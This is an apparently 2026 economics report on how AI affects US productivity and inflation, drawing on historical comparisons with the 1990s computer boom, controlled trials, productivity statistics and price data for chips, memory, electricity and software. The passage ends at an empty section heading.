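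People now apply the theory to AI. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan (2026) note in *Monetary Policy During Technological Transformation* that AI investment has surged since late 2022 while TFP growth has stayed near its historical average. They consider this consistent with the early part of a J-curve, but it's equally consistent with AI doing little for productivity. Separate measurements of the hidden investment, or a dip and recovery in individual firms' productivity, would be better evidence. Economists have reported such a dip in factories that use AI.

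### Pricing a better computer

To measure how much falling computer prices lowered inflation, statisticians have to account for improvements in the machines. They compare models on sale at the same time to estimate how much buyers pay for extra speed and memory. Suppose a computer costs $2,000 and the next year's model is much faster but costs the same. If the new model would have sold for $2,500 a year earlier, its quality-adjusted price has fallen 20%.

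The result depends heavily on what counts as quality. The official US index for computers fell less than half as fast as Nordhaus's measure, which covers only the cost of performing calculations. The official index uses the prices of features such as memory and clock speed, and much of a computer's price pays for things other than calculation. In late 2005 a Dell desktop cost $809, including $218 for the processor. The official index is probably closer to what happened to the price of a useful office machine, though Nordhaus's measure better describes the progress of computing.

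Quality adjustment can also fail after working well for years. The official price index for microprocessors fell about 50% a year until 2007, then more slowly, and barely fell in 2012. Byrne and colleagues found that processors were still improving by roughly 30% a year. Intel had stopped cutting the list prices of many older chips when better ones appeared, and it may have been selling them at unrecorded discounts. Measuring the prices of today's AI software involves similar difficulties.

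If margins were steady, the "making IT" line in the table also gives a rough estimate of the effect on inflation. For given wages and other input costs, more efficient production of IT lowered inflation in the price of US business output by about 0.7 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2004, compared with about 0.4 points in the two decades before. The faster efficiency gains after 1995 therefore lowered inflation by only a further third of a point a year. The direct effect on consumer prices was presumably smaller, because businesses bought much of the equipment.

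### Why services kept getting dearer

In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' consumer price index, service prices rose by about a third between 1995 and 2004, while goods prices rose by about an eighth. The Baumol effect explains much of the difference. In 1998, hourly pay at US corporations outside finance rose 4.0% and productivity rose 3.8%, so unit labour costs rose only 0.2%. In a nursing home that matched that pay rise with no productivity growth, labour costs per patient would have risen the full 4%.

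Some of the rise in service prices may be measurement error. Statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, but it's much harder to tell whether this year's legal advice or medical treatment is better than last year's. When they miss an improvement, they record too much inflation and too little productivity growth. AI could make this problem worse if it improves the quality of services more than it lowers their prices.

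### Computing's share of the economy

Cheap computing has also become a smaller part of the US economy since 2000, even though smartphones, cloud computing and the internet spread to almost everyone in that time. A chart in Jones's May 2026 talk shows that IT's share of US value added stayed between about 3% and 4.5% from 1985 to 2025.

Jones takes this as evidence of weak links. He points out that a phone now holds 100 million times as many transistors as a device of the early 1970s, yet incomes have grown far less. But computers' share of the capital stock rose more than twentyfold between 1945 and 2000. A likely reason is that computers kept taking over new tasks, such as payroll, stock control and typesetting. AI could do the same, so the fall in computers' share since 2000 doesn't rule out a long period in which AI's share of the economy grows.

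### Greenspan's choice

In 1996 US unemployment was low by the standards of the time, and some Fed officials wanted to raise interest rates before wages and prices began rising faster. Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chair, thought computers were raising productivity more than the statistics showed, and that the economy could therefore grow faster without inflation. The Fed kept its rate at 5.25% for the rest of that year. Warsh has cited this decision as a precedent for how the Fed should treat AI.

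Greenspan's reasoning resembles the accounting equation for prices, wages, productivity and margins. *FOMC Learning and Productivity Growth (1985-2003)* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2010), a study of the Fed's meeting transcripts, quotes his later explanation that hourly pay and profit margins were both rising while price growth was contained, which implied that productivity was growing faster. He also distrusted the official data, which implied that productivity in unincorporated service businesses had been falling for two decades. Two Fed economists judged this implausible in a 1996 study, but they didn't find that productivity growth had sped up, so Greenspan was still relying largely on profits, orders and what business contacts told him.

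The inference could have been wrong, because cheaper imports can also hold prices down while wages and margins rise. But he turned out to be right about productivity. Unemployment fell from 4.9% in 1997 to 4.0% in 2000 without a large rise in inflation, and later data confirmed that productivity growth had picked up from about 1995.

The Fed's economists were slow to accept that productivity growth had picked up, and they doubted that it would hold inflation down for long. In February 1998 they simulated a decade in which trend productivity growth was one percentage point higher. In the simulation, pay growth rose to match within a year, so unit labour costs grew as fast as before. They also warned that demand would grow before supply did, as in the St. Louis Fed's recent AI simulations.

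Greenspan came to share that worry as stock prices soared. The Fed raised its rate from 4.75% in June 1999 to 6.5% in May 2000. Greenspan recommended the last increase, of half a point, even though he saw no evidence that underlying inflation was getting worse. Stock prices had already begun to fall, and a recession started in March 2001. By 2002 the Fed worried that strong productivity growth and weak demand might together cause deflation.

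These years also show that the productivity trend is hard to estimate while it is changing. Fed economists raised their estimate from about 1% a year in 1997 to 3.5% in August 2000, then cut it to about 2% for 2001. Actual growth from 2000 to 2006 averaged almost 2.9%, so their estimates were too low at the start, too high at the peak and too low again after the crash. Liberty Street Economics gives a different warning, that Greenspan judged the productivity trend correctly but this didn't prevent a bubble in technology shares.

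In Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan's new model, firms must invest in reorganisation before they benefit from a technology, so unlike the St. Louis Fed's earlier model, it can be used to test whether higher interest rates slow adoption. In the model, a central bank that responds aggressively to inflation dampens the early boom but has little effect on how fast firms adopt the technology. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan also found that since 2023, bank credit for investment has grown about 6% more for firms in industries that supply the AI build-out than for the same banks' other borrowers, even though the suppliers' loan rates rose 0.4 percentage points more. This supports the model only weakly, because credit might have grown faster at lower rates and the data cover AI's suppliers more than the firms that adopt it.

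### How 2026 differs from 1996

Greenspan's patience is often described as easy money, but interest rates in 1996 were high by today's standards.

| | 1996 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation on the Fed's preferred index | About 2% | 3.7% |
| The Fed's interest rate | 5.25% | 3.75–4% |
| Interest rate minus inflation | About 3% | About 0% |
| Federal budget deficit | 1.4% of GDP | About 6% of GDP (2025) |
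| Tariffs | Low | Much higher after the increases of 2025 |

In 1996 the Fed held its rate steady at about three points above inflation. In 2026 its rate is barely above inflation, so holding it steady would mean a much looser policy than in 1996. The neutral rate may have been higher in the 1990s, which would explain part of the difference but probably not all of it.

Other forces also held prices down in the 1990s. Fed economists expected growing imports of cheap goods to restrain inflation, and Greenspan said in 1999 that spare factory capacity around the world stopped US firms from raising prices. The federal budget moved into surplus in 1998, which restrained demand. Axios' *Why the AI economy might not be 1990s redux* (2025) points out that globalisation and demography helped lower inflation then, but that these effects are now weakening. Tariffs and large deficits now add upward pressure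 on prices.

AI investment is comparable in scale to investment during the dot-com boom, and on Melina and Villa's ambitious path it passes the dot-com peak by 2029. According to Liberty Street Economics, the largest AI companies committed roughly $300 billion to capital investment in 2025, about 1% of GDP. Late that year, their investment began to exceed the cash they earned from operations, and they raised more than $100 billion of new debt. If AI's returns disappoint, lenders such as insurers and pension funds could therefore lose money, as well as shareholders.

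Productivity statistics alone can't settle whether the comparison with the computer boom holds. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, notes that US output per hour grew at an annual rate of only 1.8% in the last quarter of 2025, against about 3% during that boom. But the official figures also looked weak in 1996, and Greenspan was right to doubt them. His better evidence was that prices were rising slowly even though pay and profit margins were increasing. Margins are wide again in 2026, but inflation is well above the Fed's target, so the same reasoning gives much less support for a hidden productivity boom. Conditions look more like 1999 than 1996, with investment surging, share prices lifting consumer spending and the Fed expected to raise rates.

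## Experiments and official statistics on AI and productivity

Greenspan had to infer a productivity boom from prices and profits, but economists studying AI can also run controlled trials, in which some people do a task with AI and others do it without. AI can lower prices for long only if it lowers costs, and trials are the most direct way to find out whether it does for a particular task. Economists can then use national statistics to check whether the savings are large across the whole economy.

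### Time savings in controlled trials

The best-known early studies used models that are now several generations old. In 2023 Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals writing tasks such as press releases and short reports. Those who could use ChatGPT took 40% less time, and graders scored their work 18% higher. *Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents while their employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Novices became faster and better, but the most experienced agents gained little speed and did slightly worse work.

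Two trials published in 2025 covered ordinary office work. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas, alone or in pairs. Individuals with AI produced ideas as good as those of pairs without it, and took about 16% less time than individuals without it.

Dillon and colleagues, in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, randomly gave some of 7,137 workers at 66 firms an AI assistant for email, meetings and writing. Those who used it spent two fewer hours a week on email, with no detectable change in the amount or mix of work they did. That saving, 5% of a 40-hour week, lowers the employer's costs only if the worker does something else useful with the time or works fewer paid hours.

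The most prominent trial to find a slowdown came from METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models. The paper's abstract, quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, describes 16 developers doing 246 tasks in mature software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, which in early 2025 mostly meant a code editor running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The sample was small, and one participant's account on domenic.me gives a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 40% for the slowdown. Both the developers and outside experts had greatly overestimated how much AI would help, which is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time it saves them.

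METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, but many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI on half the tasks. Developers who gained the most from AI had the most reason to refuse, so those who took part probably gained less than those who didn't. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and estimated a 6% speedup overall, and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time. According to the blog Birchtree, METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI by early 2026, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

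None of these trials used the models of late 2026. In November, Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* tested six recent models on tasks from its own staff's work. No model reached the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Measured against that standard, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the main findings.

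Epoch's test measures the quality of AI's work, not how much time it saves its user. A report that is 82% of the way to a professional standard could save most of a day or almost no time, depending on how long it takes someone to find and fix the parts that fall short.

### Hulten's rule

Charles Hulten, an economist, published a rule in 1978 that turns savings on particular tasks into a gain for the whole economy:

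economy-wide gain = affected tasks' share of total costs × saving on those tasks

Suppose businesses spend $5 of every $100 on bookkeeping, and AI makes bookkeeping 20% cheaper. They can produce the same output for $99. The dollar they save pays for other work, so the economy can produce about 1% more. Even a very large saving on a task that accounts for 0.1% of costs would raise output much less.

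The rule is an approximation for small changes, but it is fairly accurate even for quite large ones. If a task that makes up 20% of costs becomes half as expensive, the rule gives a 10% cost saving. The exact saving is 10% if firms can't substitute the cheaper task for other inputs, 11.4% if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and 12.9% if it is 1. A more important assumption is that workers soon use the time AI frees to do something equally valuable, and there was no sign of this in the Dillon trial.

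### From 0.07 to 1.24 points a year

Daron Acemoglu applied the rule to AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024).

| Step in Acemoglu's calculation | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of work exposed to AI | 19.9% |
| Part of that work worth automating within ten years | 23% |
| Share of work affected (19.9% × 23%) | 4.6% |
| Saving on labour in affected tasks | 27% |
| Saving on the total cost of those tasks | 14.4% |
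| Gain in total factor productivity over ten years (4.6% × 14.4%) | 0.66% |

That is just under 0.07 percentage points a year. The labour saving of 27% is the average of Noy and Zhang's 40% and the 14% in an earlier version of the customer-support study. Labour is a little over half the cost of the tasks, so the saving is 14.4% of their total cost. Acemoglu then lowered the total to 0.53%, because trials had mostly covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

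His 23% came from a computer vision study that estimated how much visual inspection work would be profitable to automate. That share depends heavily on the price of AI, and language models don't need the same costly set-up for each task. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel kept Acemoglu's formula in *AI and Growth* (2024) but used other studies, in which AI can help with far more work and falling computing costs make more automation worthwhile. Their median estimate is 0.68 percentage points a year, ten times Acemoglu's, within a range of 0.07 to 1.24.

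A gain of 0.68 points a year comes to about 7% over a decade. If AI still saves 14.4% on each affected task, it would have to reach nearly half of all work to produce that. If it saves twice as much, a quarter of all work would be enough.

Economists at the OECD, a research and policy organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated in *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024) that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth. They assumed that AI makes the affected work about 30% more productive and that 23% to 40% of firms use it after ten years. Their model includes many industries, which allows it to account for the Baumol effect. To get the same results from Acemoglu's simpler multiplication, AI would have to be able to help with about 36% to 50% of work, rather than the 20% he used.

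The three estimates therefore differ mostly on how much work AI will affect. All three date from 2024, so their adoption forecasts can now be compared with early data.

### The same calculation with current adoption

About a quarter of US businesses now use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, a December 2026 Fortune article. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. In a third-quarter 2026 Gallup survey, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, 53% of employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily.

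Adoption has already reached the lower of the rates the OECD assumed for ten years ahead. But the Census Bureau counts a firm as a user even if only one employee in marketing uses a chatbot. The calculation therefore also needs the share of suitable tasks for which people in those firms use AI. No good economy-wide measure of that share exists, so the table uses 25% and 100%.

| Assumptions about work and savings | AI used for a quarter of suitable tasks | AI used for all suitable tasks |
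|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu: 20% of work suitable, 14.4% saving | 0.18% | 0.72% |
| Near the OECD's upper case: 50% suitable, 30% saving | 0.94% | 3.75% |

*Total gain in productivity so far, if a quarter of the economy uses AI.*

These are total gains since firms began using AI, not gains per year. They may be somewhat low, since large firms are more likely to use AI, so the quarter of businesses that use it employ more than a quarter of workers. Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, gave a similar estimate to Feng (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), saying that AI may have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. A gain of that size would be hard to see in national statistics, since revisions to them can be larger.

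### US productivity in 2025 and 2026

US output per hour has grown by a little over 2% a year recently, and growth was faster in 2024, when fewer firms used AI.

| Period | Growth in output per hour |
|---|---|
| 2024, annual average | 3.0% |
| 2025, annual average | 2.1% |
| Year to the second quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

*US business outside farming. From CME Group, Used Car News and the Bureau of Labor Statistics.*

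The latest figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Quarterly figures are much more erratic. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 1.4% in the second quarter of 2026 and 3.6% in the third. The bureau first reported 2.8% for the last quarter of 2025, then revised it to 1.8%.

Unit labour costs fell at an annual rate of 0.7% in the third quarter, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). If that continued and profit margins held steady, it would lower prices slightly. But unit labour costs rose at a rate of 4.4% in the last quarter of 2025, when hourly pay jumped, so one good quarter is little evidence of a trend. In manufacturing, productivity rose only 0.3% in the third quarter and unit labour costs rose 2.7%.

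The economist Chad Syverson, who helped originate the productivity J-curve, reviewed the longer record in August 2026 for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. Output per hour grew about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and has grown about 2.2% a year since mid-2022. If the faster rate lasted for a decade, income per person would be 7% higher than otherwise. That gain would be substantial, but the acceleration is smaller than the one between 1995 and 2004.

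AI is unlikely to have started this acceleration, which began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when investment in AI was still small. Syverson points to another possible cause, the surge in new businesses and job changes during the pandemic. In the November 2026 staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues judge that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that most of the pickup has earlier causes. But they expect large and lasting effects eventually.

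Brynjolfsson is more optimistic about the present. In the Financial Times in February 2026, he estimated that productivity had grown about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade, and argued that firms were starting to benefit from their earlier investment in AI. Official figures later put growth lower, at 2.1% for the year as a whole and 2.5% from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. This weakens the evidence for his explanation without refuting it.

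Other measures show weaker growth. The San Francisco Fed adjusts productivity for how hard firms are running their people and machines, and Frey notes that this measure grew only 0.2% over the year to the end of 2025. The adjustment is an estimate, because nobody observes effort directly. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Feng that total factor productivity didn't drive the growth of 2024 and 2025, and that it has fallen in 2026. Syverson thinks the acceleration since mid-2022 appears in total factor productivity too. If Mihov is right about the period since 2024, workers are producing more mainly because they have more equipment, which employers have to pay for.

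### Which industries are behind the pickup

If AI were already raising national productivity, the industries that use it most should have sped up most. The Kansas City Fed tested this in a February 2026 bulletin, using data up to mid-2025. Productivity has grown about 2.5% a year since late 2022, compared with 1.2% in the 2010s, but the growth came from fewer industries. The industries that contributed most, which make up 36% of the economy, produced all of the net growth, and the rest added nothing on balance.

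The largest contributors were retail, information, professional and technical services, and real estate. Information and professional services use AI heavily, but retail doesn't. Manufacturing's contribution also increased more than the information sector's, although manufacturers report using AI less.

In the bank's data, industries with 10 percentage points more AI use had productivity growth about 2 percentage points a year faster. But differences in AI use accounted for only 3% of the variation in how much each industry's contribution had increased since the 2010s, probably because many of the industries that now use AI were growing quickly before it arrived. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, also found faster growth in the industries most exposed to AI, and the gap changed little over time.

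Syverson compared industries' contributions in 2019–2025 with those in 2007–2019. Industries that adopted more AI tended to improve more, but the link was weak enough to be due to chance. It became more than twice as strong when he left out retail, since a single sector can change the result when there are so few. He admits that dropping an industry that doesn't fit the pattern after seeing the results is risky.

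The most striking sign of an AI effect comes from the information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecoms and data centres. Output per worker there rose 13.7% in the year to mid-2026, according to FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). The average since 2010 was 7.7%. The sector makes up roughly 5% of GDP, so by Hulten's rule the extra six percentage points would add about 0.3 points to national growth.

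Some of that may come from selling AI rather than using it. A new data centre adds a lot of output and very few workers, so it raises the sector's output per worker even if nobody does their job any better. Figures for publishers and software firms alone would be a better test of whether AI makes office work cheaper, and the Kansas City Fed found that publishing's contribution had grown.

### Why savings on tasks may not raise output

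Checking can use up much of the time that AI saves. Suppose an analyst takes 60 minutes to write a report. AI drafts it in 5 minutes and the analyst spends 40 minutes checking it, which saves 15 minutes. If one draft in five is so poor that the analyst has to start again, the average time rises to 57 minutes, and if one in four is that poor, AI saves no time at all. AI can therefore improve a great deal with little benefit to the user before a small further gain in reliability makes it worth using.

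Work may also have to wait for other steps, the weak links of the growth models. If an architect finishes drawings in two days instead of ten but the planning office takes 60 days, the client gets permission after 62 days instead of 70. Soto and colleagues make the same point about programmers, noting that trials measure how fast they write code and not how much useful software their employer ships.

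A third possibility is that most firms barely use AI. Furman divides firms into three groups. Some have become less productive because they pay people to experiment with AI before they know how to use it. Most haven't used it much. Perhaps 10% have learned to use it well and made large gains. If those firms became 20% more productive and another fifth of firms became 5% less productive, national productivity would rise by only 1%. Furman finds this encouraging, since the other firms can copy the successful ones even if AI stops improving.

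The losses in Furman's first group are the early part of the J-curve. They may also help explain why executives perceive larger gains from AI than researchers can find in measures such as revenue (Fortune, 2026).

Official statistics may also miss real gains. Statisticians often estimate a service industry's output by dividing its revenue by a price index. If a law firm uses AI to halve its fees and serves the same number of clients, its revenue falls by half. If the price index misses the fee cut, the firm's measured output also falls by half, and the statistics show a large fall in productivity with no change in prices. The official data are therefore weakest when AI makes a service cheaper to provide and the provider passes the saving on, which is the case most relevant to this report.

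Better data could separate these explanations.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Checking uses up the saved time | Drafting gets faster while review takes longer; gains are largest where software can test the result |
| Work waits for other steps | Steps done with AI finish sooner, but firms complete no more orders and unfinished work piles up |
| Firms barely use AI | Output per hour rises at heavy users and stays flat elsewhere |
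| Firms are still reorganising | Productivity dips at new adopters and recovers within a few years |
| Statisticians miss the gain | Simple counts, such as insurance claims settled per hour, rise faster than official productivity |

Several of these could be true at once. Comparing heavy and light users is also flawed, because well-run firms may both adopt AI early and grow quickly for other reasons. A trial would avoid that problem if it gave AI to some whole offices and not to others, then counted finished work over a year or two. It would also show whether workers make use of the time they save.

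Syverson says earlier technologies may have held down measured productivity for well over a decade, so several more years of ordinary national productivity growth wouldn't rule out the J-curve. But if firms that reorganised around AI in 2023 still produce no more per hour in 2028 than similar firms that didn't, reorganisation costs will be a weak explanation for the lack of gains.

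## Price data on the AI building boom

The AI build-out has so far affected prices more clearly than productivity. *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation* (O'Trakoun 2026), a note from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, finds most of the evidence of price effects in producer prices, the prices businesses receive for their output. Semiconductors and other electronic components cost 26.0% more in April 2026 than a year earlier, the largest rise since records began in 1984. Application software prices rose 8.5% in the year to May, also a record. Consumers paid 14.5% more for software and accessories in May, which added over 0.15 percentage points to inflation on the Fed's preferred measure, the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) index.

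Chip prices have kept rising since then. In September they were again 26% higher than a year earlier (EconoTimes, *U.S. Semiconductor and Component Price Index Hits Second-Highest Level Since 2007*, 2026). Electronic component prices rose another 4.2% in October alone (Rugaber, *Wholesale inflation declined last month yet remains stubbornly elevated*, 2026). The semiconductor price index had fallen every calendar year from 1994 to 2021. The current boom has raised chip prices, whereas during the computer boom of the 1990s chips became cheaper even as investment surged, which helped hold down inflation.

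### From data centres to phones

AI models need a great deal of memory, and chip manufacturers can't quickly make much more of it because a new factory takes years to build. Pooja Sriram, an economist at Barclays, told CNN that manufacturers have instead moved production towards the fast, very profitable memory that data centres use. That leaves less for phones and laptops.

A phone doesn't work without memory, so phone makers will pay far more rather than go without it, and even a modest shortage can raise the price a lot. Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026) report in *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation*, a Federal Reserve note, that world prices of flash memory, the kind that stores files, more than doubled in a year. They also found that the average price of the 20 best-selling flash drives on shopping sites had risen about 70% since November 2025.

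Device makers have started to pass these costs on. In June 2026 Apple raised the prices of some of its most popular products by roughly 20%, and Microsoft raised Xbox prices by about 25%. CNN reports that both companies blamed the cost of components. US consumer prices for computers and peripherals rose nearly 6% in the three months to October, an annual rate of 25%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Computer and Peripheral Prices Rise at a 25% Annualized Pace* (2026). Smartphone prices also rose by a record amount in October. Because the computer index adjusts for quality, it rises only when prices go up faster than the machines improve.

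Higher memory prices probably raise the prices of cheap phones most in percentage terms. Suppose a $600 phone contains $50 of memory and a $150 phone contains $25. If memory doubles in price and the makers pass on exactly the added cost, the $600 phone's price rises 8% and the $150 phone's price rises 17%.

The average price that people pay for a phone would be a poor measure of inflation if makers sold fewer cheap models. If half of buyers choose a $150 phone and half choose a $600 one, the average is $375. If the cheap phone's share then drops to 30%, the average rises 24% to $465, even though neither phone costs more. Consumer price indexes try to compare the prices of similar products, so this shift should have little effect on them.

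### Electricity and grid equipment

Power supply also grows more slowly than demand. PJM Interconnection, the largest US grid operator, says developers can build or expand data centres two to three times as fast as power companies can add the generation to serve them. Data centres are willing to pay what power producers ask, which raises wholesale electricity prices and then household prices.

Utilities also need more equipment to connect data centres. O'Trakoun reports that the price of switchgear, which controls and protects electrical circuits, has been rising by more than 10% a year, nearly as fast as during the pandemic shortages. Prices for engineering services for utilities and power projects rose 7.3% in the year to May, the largest increase since records began in 2009. Utilities usually recover such costs from customers over many years, so most of these increases probably haven't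 reached household bills yet.

Household electricity prices rose about twice as fast in 2025 as in earlier years, and faster still in the first five months of 2026. They then fell 1% in June, which left them 4% higher than a year earlier. They rose 0.9% in October, the largest monthly increase in six months.

A 4% increase in electricity prices adds $6 a month to a $150 household bill. Electricity makes up about 2.5% of consumer spending, so the increase adds about 0.1 percentage points to inflation. Data centres cause only part of the increase. CNN also mentions coal plant closures, extreme weather, ageing infrastructure and the switch to electric heating and vehicles. If prices would otherwise have risen at half the rate, as the comparison for 2025 suggests, all the new pressures combined cost this household $3 a month and add 0.05 points to inflation. Households near large clusters of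 data centres may well pay more than the average.

The build-out also competes with other construction for copper, wiring and workers. Thierry Wizman, a strategist at the financial firm Macquarie, points out that construction wages are rising clearly faster than wages in general, which may be making houses more expensive. In the short run, AI is probably raising construction costs, though many people hope it will lower them.

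### AI, oil and tariffs

Most of the rise in US inflation has causes other than the AI building boom. Xinhua's *U.S. core PCE inflation hits 3-year high in October* (2026) reports that the PCE index rose 3.8% in the year to October, and 3.3% without food and energy. In July, Mark Zandi, the chief economist of Moody's Analytics, estimated that AI was adding about 0.2 percentage points to inflation. That is about a ninth of the gap between October's 3.8% rate and the Fed's 2% target.

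Zandi also said that AI's effect on prices costs each household just over $375 a year. This seems too high for a typical family, since an extra 0.2% on a budget of $80,000 is $160, and $375 would require annual spending of almost $190,000. The estimate may include spending on households' behalf, such as health care that employers and the government pay for, or the 0.2% may be rounded.

The war with Iran has had a much more visible effect on energy prices than the AI building boom. In August, producer prices for diesel rose 24.1% in one month, according to BLS's *Producer Price Indexes* (2026), while prices for household electricity fell 0.5%. Diesel had become cheaper by October, but truck freight rose 3.9% that month and food 1.3%, as earlier fuel costs spread to other prices. Rugaber links a 3.1% rise in industrial chemicals to AI demand, but many of these chemicals come from oil and gas,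 so the war is at least as likely a cause.

Tariffs don't explain the rise in memory prices well. Flash drive prices hardly changed in the year before November 2025, although the United States raised tariffs sharply during that year. Prices are also rising in countries where US tariffs don't apply. In India, inflation in information and communication equipment rose from 4.94% in September to 7.75% in October, and the finance ministry blamed the AI-driven chip shortage, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Driven Chip Shortage Pushes Up Consumer Electronics Prices in India* (2026). Tariffs and memory prices both raise the price of a laptop sold in the United States, and the official index can't separate their effects.

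Zandi's estimate falls within the range of 0.1 to 0.25 points that Melina and Villa's model gives for the build-out when they use the historical elasticity. This is weak confirmation, because the two probably measure different things. CNN describes price increases in a handful of categories, such as electronics and power. The model also includes the general effect of extra spending on wages and prices, which nobody can read directly from a price index. AP (2026) reports that many Fed officials blame data centres for faster price rises, and they may be thinking of this broader effect.

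### Mismeasured software prices

The software figure is the least reliable of these numbers, partly because of its weight in the index. The category makes up 1.2% of the PCE index without food and energy, but only 0.035% of the equivalent consumer price index (CPI), the better-known measure. *AI Buildout Adds to Fed's Inflation Concerns* (Hoenig, 2026) reports that CPI prices for software and accessories rose a record 17% in the year to June. Because the category's weight is so small, that added only about 0.005 points to CPI inflation.

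The weights differ because the PCE index uses sales reported by businesses, while the CPI uses spending reported by households. Businesses reported selling $95 billion of software to consumers in 2017, or about $750 per household. Households reported spending an average of $35 on software, apps and portable memory in 2024. Barbarino and colleagues note that the business figure may include software that people buy for work, while households may forget purchases. The true figure is probably in between, in which case software added less than the 0.15 points in O'Trakoun's note.

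The other problem is accounting for changes in quality. Statisticians follow the price of the same product from month to month. This used to capture software improvements fairly well, because companies would discount the old version when a better one came out. Subscriptions now improve continuously, so there is no old version to discount. Microsoft raised the price of a personal Office subscription by 43% when it added Copilot, its AI assistant. The quality-adjusted price hasn't risen for customers who find Copilot worth the extra money, but it has risen by the full 43% for those who never use it. The official CPI method makes no quality adjustment for software.

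Barbarino and colleagues estimated how much of the recent price increase might be an error. Prices in the category rose at an annual rate of 73% from November 2025 to March 2026, after falling about 5% a year for decades. They first removed flash drives and blank discs, which are in the CPI category but not in the PCE one. Then they compared successive models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose scores on AI tests improved by an average of 39% over the four months. They counted either a quarter or half of that improvement as better software.

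| Adjustment | Added to core inflation, as published | With software at full weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Remove flash drives and discs | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Also count a quarter of AI test gains | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Also count half of AI test gains | 0.01 | 0.02 |

*Percentage points, at annual rates, on the PCE index without food and energy. From Barbarino and colleagues; the last column is recalculated from their figures.*

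The calculation that removes flash drives seems to contain a mistake. It subtracts the drives' contribution but leaves software with only 70% of the category's weight, although the PCE category contains no drives. In the same calculation, drives and discs rose at an annual rate of 71% and software at 74%. If software gets the full weight, removing the drives changes almost nothing, and the case for a large error depends on quality.

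The quality adjustment is also uncertain. Counting a quarter of the test gains assumes that consumer software gets about 33% better a year. That may be reasonable for an AI assistant, but the category also includes video games and other programs that don't improve just because a language model gets better at mathematics. The official figures probably overstate software inflation, but even the quarter adjustment, which cuts the contribution in half, may go too far.

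The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the PCE index, changed its method on 30 September. BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) describes a new software index that combines the CPI series with producer prices for games and web hosting. The new index should reflect a better mix of products, but it doesn't add an adjustment for AI features. Analysts expected the software change, together with changes to legal services and investment advice, to lower core inflation by about 0.2 points, according to Axios' *Measurement tweaks will make inflation data look better* (2026).

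The change in how investment advice prices are measured also affects this data, because the AI boom has raised share prices. If an adviser charged 1% of a portfolio and the portfolio grew 20%, the old method recorded a 20% price increase. In July, FXStreet (2026) estimated that inflation in this category over the year was 22% by the old method and about 13% by the new one. Some of the inflation that people might attribute to AI was therefore a side effect of rising share prices.

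### The falling price of AI

Although AI's inputs are getting more expensive, AI of a given quality is getting cheaper to run. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate by Gundlach and others that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year. At that rate, a task that takes $3 of computing now would take $1 next year if computing prices stayed the same. If computing became 26% more expensive, like chips in general, the task would cost $1.26, which is still a fall of 58%. The price of ordinary computing fell by about 40% a year before 2005. These savings go to the company that runs the model, however, and customers benefit only if it passes them on.

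Consumer price indexes can miss most of this fall. If a chatbot subscription stays at $20 a month while the model behind it improves, the index shows no change. The index can even rise while the price per question falls. If a customer pays $10 a month and asks 100 questions, and a year later pays $12 and asks 200, the price per question has fallen 40%, from 10 cents to 6, but the index records a 20% increase. Barbarino and colleagues think some software companies are raising subscription prices to cover the computing costs of heavier use.

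If each task costs a third as much, total spending on AI rises only if people run more than three times as many tasks. Firms and consumers are adopting AI quickly. Newer models can also work through much longer software tasks, so a single request can use far more computing. Many customers choose the newest model even though last year's is cheaper. Investment also depends on expected demand. CNN puts AI investment in 2026 at around $750 billion, much of it for capacity that companies hope to use later. The cost of each task can therefore fall while demand from data centres raises the prices of memory, electricity and electricians' labour.

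### Is this a temporary shortage?

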